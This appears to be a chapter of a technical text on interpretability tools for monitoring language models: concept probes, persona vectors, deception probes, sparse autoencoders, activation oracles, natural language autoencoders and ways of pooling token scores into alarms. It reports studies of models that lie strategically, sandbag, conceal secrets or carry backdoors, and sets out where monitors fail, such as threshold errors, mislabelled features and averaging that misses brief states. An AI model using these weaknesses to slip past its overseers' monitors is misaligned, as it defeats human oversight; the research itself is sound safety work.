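K_M measures the similarity between two activations, which falls as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by L. The matrix M determines how much each direction counts towards the distance. It starts as the identity matrix, so all directions count equally at first. The algorithm chooses the weights αᵢ to make f match the labels. At each training activation, it then computes the gradient ∇f, which points in the direction where the prediction changes fastest. It averages the matrices ∇f(∇f)ᵀ over the training activations to get a new M. In the next round, differences along the directions that affected the prediction count for more. After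 several rounds, the algorithm takes the top eigenvector of M, the direction along which the prediction changes most, as the concept direction.

The gradients themselves can cancel when averaged. Suppose a concept is present whenever the first coordinate is far from zero, whether positive or negative, and the predictor has learned f(x) = x₁². The gradient is (2, 0) at the point (1, 0) and (−2, 0) at the point (−1, 0), so the average is zero. The difference of means would also be zero if the examples were symmetrical about the origin. But the outer product of each gradient with itself is the same matrix, with 4 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and its top eigenvector is (1, 0), the right direction.

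To detect a concept, Beaglehole and colleagues take one or more of these directions from every layer, score the activation along each, and train a final predictor on all the scores. As few as 64 labelled prompts can be enough for one concept.

The gain from the non-linear step is fairly small. On a test of whether answers contain hallucinations (made-up claims), using Llama-3.1-8B, logistic regression at the best single layer was 92.8% accurate and RFM was 91.6%. When Beaglehole and colleagues applied directions learned from question answering to hallucinations in general, RFM did better, with 82.0% accuracy compared with 78.6% for linear regression and 71.0% for logistic regression. But combining all the layers raised linear regression to 84.0%, and the best combination involving RFM reached 84.6%, so most of the improvement came from using more layers.

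The *Science* paper applies the method on a much larger scale. According to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, the researchers looked for 512 concepts in five classes: fears, experts, moods, preferences for places, and personas. For "conspiracy theorist", they trained on 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 others. When they strengthened the resulting direction and asked a model about the "Blue Marble" photograph of the Earth, it answered as a conspiracy theorist would. This is good evidence that the direction affects the model's output, but weaker evidence that it would work as an alarm, which also needs to produce few false positives on ordinary text.

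### Persona vectors

All these methods need labelled examples that someone has to write or find. Chen and colleagues (2025) automated this step for persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. Their method's only input is a description of the trait in ordinary language, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

Suppose the description is "tells users what they want to hear". A capable language model writes system prompts that encourage the trait, others that discourage it, and questions that give the trait a chance to appear. The model under study answers the questions under both sorts of prompt. A judge model then rates each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait, and the researchers discard answers that didn't turn out as intended. The direction at each layer is the difference of means:

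```
v = average of (P − N) over the question–prompt pairs that passed the filter
```

In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), P is the activation for an answer that shows the trait and N is the activation for its counterpart, each averaged over all the tokens in the answer. A pair is kept only if the judge scored one answer at least 50 and the other below 50. *Neural Transparency* (2025) uses five pairs of system prompts and 400 answers from a small Llama model, and filters the answers individually instead of in pairs. The method scales well because nobody has to write examples by hand. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses the same method for 240 traits, from "speculative" to "acerbic", with 2,400 answers for each trait under each type of prompt.

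The vector depends on how the prompt-writing model and the judge model interpret the description, so a vague description will probably give an imprecise vector. The answers in each pair also differ in their text, because only one shows the trait, so the direction may partly represent flattering words rather than an inclination to flatter. Such a direction can still measure a trait in text the model has already written, but a text monitor could do that too.

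### A deception probe from data to result

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a probe to detect strategic deception in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Their training pairs avoid the problem of differing text. Bajwa and Poesio used the same design to build a probe for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The training data comes from 306 true statements, each placed in two conversations. In both, the user asks for a fact and the assistant responds with the statement, but the system prompt describes the assistant as honest in one and deceptive in the other. Each statement is missing its last five words, so one response stops at "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", where the model could still tell the truth or lie. The probe is trained only on activations from the response, which is identical in both conversations, so it can't succeed just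 by finding the word "deceptive" in the system prompt. The difference between the activations should represent the model's intention to complete the fact deceptively.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained the probe, a logistic regression with λ = 10, on activations from layer 22 of 80, rescaled so that every entry has mean zero and variance one. A response's score is the average of the probe's scores on its tokens.

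The test scenarios look quite different from the training pairs. They include a model that conceals insider trading and one that sandbags, meaning it deliberately does badly on safety evaluations. Another test, called Roleplaying, has 371 scenarios in which the model plays a character with an incentive to lie, each with one honest and one deceptive answer. The original probe had an AUROC of 96.4% on Roleplaying.

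Bajwa and Poesio's best probe reached only 70.6% on the same test. They think model size is the most plausible reason, but they didn't run their version on a larger model. Their best probe reached 99.2% on another set of scenarios where, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive answers are identical and only the system prompt differs. In the test that gave 70.6%, the answers themselves differed, as they usually do outside an experiment.

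An alarm also needs a threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses (its recall) at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, recall fell to 73.2%. AUROC doesn't reveal this kind of error because it doesn't depend on which threshold is chosen.

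Other deception probes show a similar gap between AUROC and recall. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 97.9%. It caught 56.8% of the bad episodes when the threshold was set for 2% false positives on neutral turns, and only 18.9% when it was set for 1%. The agents were Gemini models, but the probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed their transcripts.

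It's also unclear whether these probes detect deception itself. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found that many respond to other things that accompany dishonesty in their training data, such as whether the model is following instructions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, trains on activations from a large amount of unlabelled text. An encoder computes the strength of every feature in its dictionary, and a decoder uses the strengths to rebuild the activation:

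```
z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)
ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec
loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ S(z)
```

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that a feature adds to the rebuilt activation ĥ, and each row of W_enc is the direction used to read the feature's strength from h. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second, S(z), penalises the use of many features. In some SAEs, S(z) is the sum of the strengths, and in others it is the number of nonzero features. TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty and keep only the k strongest features.

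Suppose a dictionary for our two-dimensional example has three features, "test", "French" and "English", with these weights and no biases:

| Feature | Encoder row | Decoder column |
|---|---|---|
| test | (1, −0.75) | (1, 0) |
| French | (0, 1.25) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| English | (0, −1.25) | (−0.6, −0.8) |

For the activation (2.6, 0.8), the encoder computes 2, 1 and −1, and ReLU turns the −1 into 0. The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8), the original activation. The dictionary can fit three features into two dimensions because no text in the example is in both French and English.

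However, the penalty can remove a weakly present concept from the reading and distort the strength of another. Let S(z) be the number of active features. If λ is 0.1, keeping both features gives a loss of 0.2 for this activation. Leaving out "French" would give the reconstruction (2.6, 0), with an error of 0.64 and a higher total loss of 0.74. If λ is 1, keeping both gives a loss of 2, and leaving out "French" gives 1.64. An SAE trained with the heavier penalty would therefore have a lower loss if it left out "French", and it would then read "test" at 2.6 instead of 2.

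Real dictionaries are far larger. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used public SAEs for Gemma-2-9B with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features. These are too many to examine by hand, so researchers usually have a language model name the features.

### How features get their names

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe the usual procedure in a 2025 post on their work with SAEs. The naming model receives the texts that activate the feature most strongly, a sample that activate it at various lower strengths, and some random texts that don't activate it. It writes a short description of what the activating texts have in common. To test the description, the researchers show a model new texts without the activations and ask it to use the description to estimate how strongly each one activates the feature. The score is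 the rank correlation between the estimates and the actual activations.

Averaging these scores can make a dictionary look better than it is. Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE in which most features each detect one specific pair of adjacent tokens, and a few uninterpretable features account for nearly all of the reconstruction. The average score would be high because most features would be easy to describe, but the features active on a typical text would be uninterpretable. They recommend weighting each feature's score by how often the feature is active. Their example is extreme, but they found that common types of SAE contain features that are active on a large share of tokens and are often uninterpretable.

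A feature's label can be broader than what the feature detects. In *The Secret Agenda*, a 2025 study of strategic lying, steering features labelled as deception failed to prevent models from lying. The researchers suggest that either the automatic labels didn't capture what the features represent or strategic deception is spread over computations that no single feature reflects. For example, a feature could be labelled as deception because it activates on stories about liars, yet be inactive when the model itself lies. A label can also be too broad because of feature absorption, where a general feature is inactive in cases that a more specific feature already covers. A feature labelled "cities" might then be inactive on "Paris".

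Feature names are probably often too narrow as well. The strongest examples tend to be the easiest to describe, and Smith and colleagues note that weak activations often don't seem interpretable. If a feature called "spiders" is also weakly active on many unrelated texts, anyone who takes every non-zero value as a sign of spiders will often be wrong.

A feature may also respond to particular words rather than the idea its name suggests. Kantamneni and colleagues used a probe on SAE features to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, and the most relevant feature was described as "mentions of living rooms". The probe did poorly when they changed the language of the sentences. The description fits both a feature for living rooms and a feature for the English phrase, and texts in a single language aren't enough to tell the two apart.

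### Probes and SAEs on the same tasks

If SAE features correspond to the concepts a model uses, a probe built from a few of them should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data. This should help most when labels are scarce or the test data is unusual. Two teams tested this in 2025, and both had hoped that SAEs would perform better.

Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence implies another. To build each SAE probe, they ran the activations through the SAE's encoder, kept the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on those features. They compared these probes with five standard methods, including logistic regression on the original activations.

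The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes to the other available methods improves performance. For each task, they picked the method with the best AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. This is fairer than trying many SAEs and reporting whichever does best on the test data. With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes were picked on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including them slightly lowered the average test AUROC.

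The result was the same under harder conditions. Kantamneni and colleagues reduced the training set to as few as two examples and varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Adding SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting. The researchers also flipped up to half of the training labels. Wrong labels make validation data unreliable, so for this test they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe had no advantage. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance in language, logistic regression generally did better.

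To see why SAE probes had failed on some tasks, the researchers took three of them and asked another language model to rank eight features for each task by how relevant their names were. On the "living room" task, one of the eight was about scientific equipment. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC by 2.4 percentage points on this task and by 5.2 on another, but the third seemed to need all eight. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that early results for SAEs often looked promising until the researchers found a stronger method to compare them with.

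Smith and colleagues looked more closely at one safety task, detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on 3,850 others from different sources, with jailbreaks (wordings designed to get round a model's refusals) that weren't in the training data. They also included harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

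A linear probe had an AUROC of 100% on the training and validation data and 99.9% on data from new sources. No single SAE feature could fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features could, and it did well on new prompts from the same sources, but it did distinctly worse on the new sources. If SAE features were the model's own concepts, one would expect the SAE probe to generalise better than the linear probe. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

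Part of the reason is that the SAE discards relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, AUROC fell by only 0.2 percentage points on new prompts from the same sources, but by 4.8 points on prompts from different sources. They also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that the SAE may represent accidental patterns just as well as relevant ones. Their results don't show which explanation is right. After these experiments and similar findings elsewhere, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

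The two studies give strong evidence that, when we can label examples of a concept, a linear probe takes less compute than an SAE and usually works better. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also found that probes built from SAE features did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting deception. These results concern particular SAEs from 2024 and 2025, so better SAEs might change this conclusion.

### Concepts nobody thought to label

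The main defence of SAEs is that their most important use is finding concepts nobody thought to look for, rather than known ones. A probe can only detect what somebody trained it to detect, and the most worrying thing about a model may be something nobody suspected. An SAE can find such a concept because it learns its dictionary without a list of concepts chosen in advance. The J-lens has the same advantage, but an SAE feature can also represent something that takes a phrase to describe.

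Smith and colleagues found a small example in their own data. One of the SAE features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones was a feature for question marks, because the harmless prompts included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions. A probe trained on this data could have scored very well by detecting punctuation, and they doubt they would have noticed if they had used only linear probes. They corrected the formatting before the main comparison, which also helped the linear probe, so the comparison slightly understates what SAEs contributed.

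But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets without an SAE, by running a linear probe over a large body of ordinary text and looking at the passages with the highest scores. If the top passages for a "harmful intent" probe are all instructions about harmless subjects, the probe is detecting something else. The method works well, but it starts from a labelled dataset, so it can't suggest a concept for which nobody has thought to train a probe. None of the comparisons between probes and SAEs tests the ability to suggest such concepts, because every task came with labels.

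An SAE's breadth also makes it laborious to use. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, one of the researchers behind the RFM work, told MIT News that unsupervised methods are like fishing with a big net, which brings in many unwanted fish to sort through, whereas his team's method uses bait for the right species. The comparison is fair when the researcher already knows which concept to look for. An SAE is better for finding an unexpected concept, but someone still has to work out what the feature represents, and there is no labelled data with which to check the name they give it. They can test the name by writing new texts with and without the supposed concept, varying the wording and language, and checking whether the feature's activation distinguishes the two sets. They can then train a linear probe on these labelled texts, and the probe will probably be the better detector.

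## Models trained to describe activations in sentences

Lenses and sparse autoencoders produce lists that someone has to interpret, and a probe only scores a concept chosen in advance. Researchers have also tried putting an activation into the input of a second language model, the verbaliser, and having it describe the activation or answer questions about it in ordinary sentences. The verbaliser usually starts as a copy of the target, the model that produced the activation.

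### Putting an activation into a prompt

A language model turns its input into vectors, so it can also accept a vector from elsewhere. Suppose the target has processed "The capital of France is", and we want to know what its activation at "is" contains. We give the verbaliser the prompt "The name of the city is ?" and replace its vector at the question mark with the target's activation. The later layers process this activation like any other vector in the residual stream, and the verbaliser might continue with "Paris".

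Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) does this without any training. It assumes that the verbaliser and the target are the same model, since another model would store its concepts along different directions. Researchers usually score it by inserting the activation at each layer of the verbaliser in turn, and counting the reading as correct if the answer appears in any of the outputs (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*). This scoring is generous, because an auditor who didn't already know the answer would have no way to choose between dozens of outputs.

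LatentQA, introduced by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt in 2024, trains the verbaliser instead. The training data are conversations in which a system prompt tells the assistant how to behave, for example to talk like a pirate. The verbaliser receives activations from part of the conversation, along with a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The researchers can mark its answer because they know the system prompt.

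### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a verbaliser with broader training, intended to answer any question about any activation. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give it a prompt containing the layer number, one placeholder token for each activation, and a question. After the oracle's second layer, they add each activation to the vector at its placeholder:

```
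h_new = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖
```

Here h is the placeholder's own vector and v is the activation, which the formula rescales to the length of h before adding it. If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20), the formula adds (0, 5) and gives (3, 9). Because of the rescaling, the oracle can accept activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations, without further adjustment.

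The training set has about a million examples of three kinds:

- 64,000 are LatentQA questions about the system prompt.
- 336,000 are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive or a statement is true.
- 600,000 ask the oracle to predict the tokens just before or just after the ones whose activations it receives.

The third kind needs no labels, so it can be made from any text. Including it also seems to help, since a mixture of 400,000 examples that contained it did better on most tests than a mixture of the same size without it.

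Karvonen and colleagues held out seven other classification datasets. They trained the oracles only on activations from the original models, before any fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). Three of their four main tests used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to conceal something. In the Taboo test, the target gives hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, the target follows an encoded instruction without revealing it, and the oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. In the third, the target answers as if the user were of one gender and denies having this information. The oracle identified the gender 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

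These results are impressive for a general-purpose tool asked a single question, but some methods that don't use activations also did well. The best of these was to have the target continue a user's message beginning "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat this method on only two of the three tests.

In the fourth test, the oracle read the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. An auditing agent using these readings identified the subject of the advice about as well as an agent using a specialised method that needed tuning for each task.

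The choice of activations also affects the result. On Taboo, a single activation from the start of the assistant's turn worked noticeably better than activations from the whole prompt, while on the other tests the whole prompt usually worked better. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't tell which choice works better. The oracle also isn't trained to express uncertainty, so it often answers when it has little evidence.

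### How a natural language autoencoder works

The question put to an oracle may suggest an answer. For example, if we ask whether the target intends to deceive the user, the oracle can give a plausible reply whatever the activation contains. Researchers also have to train an oracle mostly on questions whose answers they already know. Natural language autoencoders avoid both problems. They use a verbaliser trained to write descriptions from which another model can rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and described it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Chalnev independently developed a similar method.

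The other model is called the reconstructor. Each training step works as follows:

1. The target processes a text. The researchers take its activation h at one layer and one token, and scale it to length one.
2. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. The activation, multiplied by a constant, replaces the embedding of a special token in this prompt. The verbaliser writes a description z of four or five short passages.
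3. The reconstructor reads z inside another fixed prompt. It has only as many layers as the target needed to produce h. A learned matrix and bias convert its activation at the last token into ĥ, an estimate of h.
4. The distance between h and ĥ determines how both models change.

```
loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²
reward for a description z = −‖h − ĥ‖²
```

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the description as input and h as the target. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, because its output is sampled text and gradients can't pass through the sampling. In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. The reward also includes a logarithm and a penalty described below.

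Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained, which compares the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation. Suppose the activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and guessing it gives a squared error of 0.5 for each. If the reconstructor returns (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9), each squared error is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.1, and the fraction of variance explained is 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8.

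Both models start as copies of the target, with the reconstructor truncated. But an unmodified copy has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a token embedding, and its descriptions were nonsense, so the researchers first gave both models some supervised training. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages that broke off at a random point and listed the four or five features most useful to a language model for predicting what came next. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This stage alone typically explained 30–40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised the figure to 60–80%.

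The verbaliser first learns to write Claude's guesses, based only on the text, about what a model would be thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, but they needed a supervised stage like this because nothing in the loss requires a description to be readable. In early runs without it, some descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. The reward therefore also penalises the verbaliser for straying too far from how it wrote at the end of the supervised stage.

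The descriptions could still contain a private code in ordinary-looking English. The researchers checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling their points. None of these changes reduced the explained variance much, so the reconstructor apparently relies on what the descriptions mean.

### The cost of a reading

A verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every token of a 10,000-token transcript at one layer would produce about 5 million tokens of description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. The J-lens, by comparison, needs one extra matrix multiplication per reading. Training a verbaliser also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

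A developer may not have to train a new autoencoder for every version of a model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) finds that an autoencoder trained on one model explains nearly as much of the variance in the activations of lightly fine-tuned versions as it does in the original's.

A monitor can also read many activations at once by averaging them. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried this on Qwen3-8B, an open model, averaging over as many as 256 tokens. Averaging made the secret word in Taboo harder to recover, because the evidence is concentrated at the start of the assistant's turn. But when the model had invented a fact and not admitted it, averaging over more tokens, up to the length of the invented passage, made the invention easier to detect. A monitor could therefore use averages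 to look for a persistent state, though it might miss a brief one.

### How accurate the descriptions are

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, each at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. They tested the descriptions in five settings where they could predict what an activation should contain, such as a user's gender or occupation when the context implies it. Scores improved over training for all three models, though some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% for the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on one classification test.

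The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 explained less variance than the other two but did best on four of the five tests. The models and their training differed too much for a fair comparison, but the results suggest that variance explained is a poor guide to how informative an autoencoder is. The tests also can't show that reading the descriptions is better than reading the transcript, since a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five.

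The descriptions also contain invented details. In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, the target model was completing a couplet about a rabbit, and the description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text.

To study such errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract and check each description's claims about the text. A substantial share of the claims were false, and that share stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims about the general theme were right most often, followed by claims about names, then claims about exact details such as quotations. Most false claims were still related to the subject. For instance, one description of a passage on Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention.

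True claims were also more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, so the researchers read descriptions for their themes and give more weight to a claim that appears several times. This is sensible, but neighbouring activations come from nearly the same context, so a verbaliser that describes one wrongly may well make the same mistake on the next.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced the errors by adding a short phase after the usual training, in which they used a judge model to reward claims that the text confirmed and penalise claims that it contradicted. The descriptions became substantially more accurate but less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged.

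These measurements all concern claims about the text, which anyone can check. A monitor would depend on claims about the target's reasoning, such as the claim that it suspects it is being tested, and we don't know how often those are false. The error rate for claims about the text may not be a good estimate, because the supervised stage gave the verbaliser practice in describing texts but no verified examples of what a model was thinking.

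### Whether descriptions add anything to the text

A verbaliser is itself a language model, so it might reconstruct the input text from the target model's activations and infer an answer using what it learned in its own training. That answer could then be mistaken for information found in the target model. Li and colleagues tested this possibility for Patchscopes and LatentQA with factual questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LatentQA averaged 64% across six kinds of question and Patchscopes averaged 38%. The same model also averaged 64% when given only the text, without activations. On a second model, the text-only version scored higher than both methods.

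A separate model was trained to reconstruct the input from the activations. An ordinary copy of Llama that read these reconstructions did about as well as LatentQA. High scores on such questions therefore don't show that a verbaliser has read anything from the activations beyond the input.

A stricter test uses facts that are in the target's weights but not in the prompt or the verbaliser's weights. Li and colleagues fine-tuned targets on biographies of invented people, then prompted them about these people. In one version of the data, each person's attributes matched the stereotype suggested by their name, and LatentQA named the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the attributes, accuracy fell to 3%, and the verbaliser's answers matched the stereotypes better than the facts the target had learned. When the countries, foods and games were wholly fictional, neither method answered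 any question correctly.

Li and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, teaching the fictional facts to the verbaliser but not to the target. LatentQA still named a person's favourite food correctly 45% of the time, although the target's activations couldn't have contained the answer. Each attribute had at most ten options, so some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but 45% is too high for luck alone. The verbaliser must have drawn some answers from its own training.

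Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with their own version of the data. On open models, their oracles answered correctly about 14% of the time despite never having been trained on the facts, compared with 5% for an untrained verbaliser. On Claude Haiku 3.5, they answered correctly 35% of the time. Together with the Taboo results, this is good evidence that verbalisers can read information that isn't in the text. But the open models answered correctly over 80% of the time when asked directly, so the oracles recovered only a small part of what those models had learned. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists recovery of the input text among the main obstacles to evaluating oracles.

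Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two replies in defence of autoencoders. Descriptions are shorter than 500 tokens and the training contexts are longer, so the verbaliser can't copy out the whole input, although it sometimes quotes from it. The verbaliser also receives only one activation, which they think leaves less room for inference than a whole transcript would. There is some support for the second reply, since Li and colleagues reconstructed text accurately from the activations at all positions together but less well from a single one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a verbaliser could still infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

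Bazzani and Mossing compared descriptions with the text more directly. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer, wording each question in 32 ways. For almost every wording, the model did better with descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than with the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with the descriptions. The descriptions made information available that Qwen3-8B couldn't report, but a stronger model monitoring the text could have found it without them.

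### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

The training objective has a weakness that better data wouldn't remove. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the reconstructor only needs enough information to identify the activation. They imagine an activation described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to identify the activation, in which case the second could be missing or false without affecting the reward. If the second claim does affect the reconstruction, the verbaliser is rewarded for moving ĥ closer to h, whether or not the claim is true.

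Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own data fit this argument. They deleted individual claims from descriptions and measured how much the reconstruction worsened. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones. But deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones, so a false claim that is close to the truth does earn some reward. The differences were too noisy to identify individual false claims, and the experiment covered only claims about the text.

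Chalnev's results also show that text can identify an activation without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that his descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but that linear probes classified the same activations better.

Longer training can make descriptions less useful. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, every test score improved over the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The descriptions then became worse at indicating a book's period and at naming a plausible technique for a maths problem, while the reconstructions kept improving. The verbaliser may have been replacing useful information with details that helped the reconstructor more.

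The reward can't establish that the descriptions are true, but this doesn't mean they are usually false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues agree that the descriptions need independent checks. One check is to edit a description. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete the rabbit couplet, the description mentioned "rabbit" as the likely rhyme. They changed the references to rabbits to mice, had the reconstructor produce an activation from each version, and added the difference to the target's activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or a word rhyming with it about half the time, so the activation evidently affected the choice of rhyme.

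Šekrst and Geld reply that independent checks are easiest for ordinary behaviour such as rhyming. For a hidden objective in a deployed model, there is no known answer to compare the description with. I find no way round this for individual readings, but tests on models with an implanted objective can at least show how often the method succeeds.

### Sentences compared with word lists

A description can express relations that a word list can't, such as who is deceiving whom. A verbaliser may also read information stored in a non-linear form, which lenses and linear probes would miss. But the target may be able to use some information that a verbaliser can't put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. A model might be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods could detect it in the activations.

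A lens's word lists are easier to check than a verbaliser's sentences. A lens always gives the same scores for the same activation, and anyone can calculate how much the activation contributed to each score. A verbaliser samples its text, so it may describe the same activation differently each time, and there is no way to trace a sentence to a particular part of the activation. Its failures are also harder to notice, because it usually still produces a fluent and plausible sentence, while a failing lens often produces obviously useless fragments.

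Some methods produce phrases and still allow these checks. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* scores a fixed set of candidate phrases against an activation. Researchers can then swap in an activation from a different text and see whether the ranking of phrases changes as it should. With free text, someone must first decide which sentences express the concept.

Researchers can also compare a description with readings from a simpler method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between their descriptions and the features of a sparse autoencoder, but the descriptions were often more specific. For example, a feature for deception might support a description's claim that deception is involved, but not its claim about who is deceiving, which is the kind of detail a sentence is meant to add.

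## From token-by-token readings to an alarm

A probe can score every token, so a response of 2,000 tokens gives 2,000 scores. A monitor has to turn these scores into one decision, such as whether to stop the response. Its designer must choose which layers to read, how to combine the scores of different tokens, and how high the result must be to raise an alarm. The same steps would work for a word's J-lens score or the strength of a sparse autoencoder feature, but the systems described here use probes.

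### Choosing and combining layers

The simplest option is to read one layer. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) looked for conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. It compared layers of Llama-3.3-70B by cross-validation, repeatedly training on most of the data and testing on the rest. Accuracy rose until layer 30 of 80 and then fell slowly. The paper used layer 31, which had done best in an earlier round of the same test. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) simply used the layer halfway through Google's model.

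A probe can also read several layers at once, by joining their activations into one long vector:

```
ψ_t = [h_t at layer 1; h_t at layer 2; …]
s_t = w · ψ_t + b
```

Here h_t is the activation at token t and s_t is the token's score. This is like giving each layer its own linear probe and adding up the scores, except that all the weights are trained together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used this design at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers++* to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a fixed collection of jailbreak attempts against Claude Sonnet 4, about 1.4% got past a probe that read every layer, and more got past probes that read fewer layers.

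Kramár and colleagues save their activations to disk and reuse them for each new probe design. This is practical for one layer, but saving every layer takes far more storage, which makes training a probe on all layers more awkward.

### Pooling the scores of different tokens

Pooling combines the token scores s₁ to s_n into a single score S. These are the common rules:

```
last token:       S = s_n
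mean:             S = (s_1 + … + s_n) / n
maximum:          S = max over t of s_t
rolling mean:     S = max over t of the mean of the last k scores up to t
moving average:   e_t = α s_t + (1 − α) e_(t−1), with e_0 = 0
                  S = max over t of e_t
attention:        a_t = exp(q · h_t) / Σ_j exp(q · h_j)
                  S = Σ_t a_t s_t
```

The rolling mean and the moving average each give a running score, and the monitor keeps that score's maximum. In the attention rule, the probe learns a second direction, q, which determines how much each token counts.

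Suppose a ten-token response has the scores −2, −2, −1, 0, 3, 4, 2, −1, −2 and −2. Tokens 5 to 7 are a short harmful passage, and the monitor raises an alarm if S is above 2. The rolling mean covers three tokens, α is 0.5, and the attention probe gives a weight of 0.31 to each of tokens 5, 6 and 7 and 0.01 to each of the others. For comparison, a second response has the same scores except that tokens 5 and 7 score −1, so only token 6 has a high score.

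| Rule | Harmful passage | Single high score |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | −2, no alarm | −2, no alarm |
| Mean | −0.1, no alarm | −0.8, no alarm |
| Maximum | 4, alarm | 4, alarm |
| Rolling mean | 3, alarm | 1, no alarm |
| Moving average | 2.59, alarm | 1.59, no alarm |
| Attention | 2.69, alarm | 0.52, no alarm |

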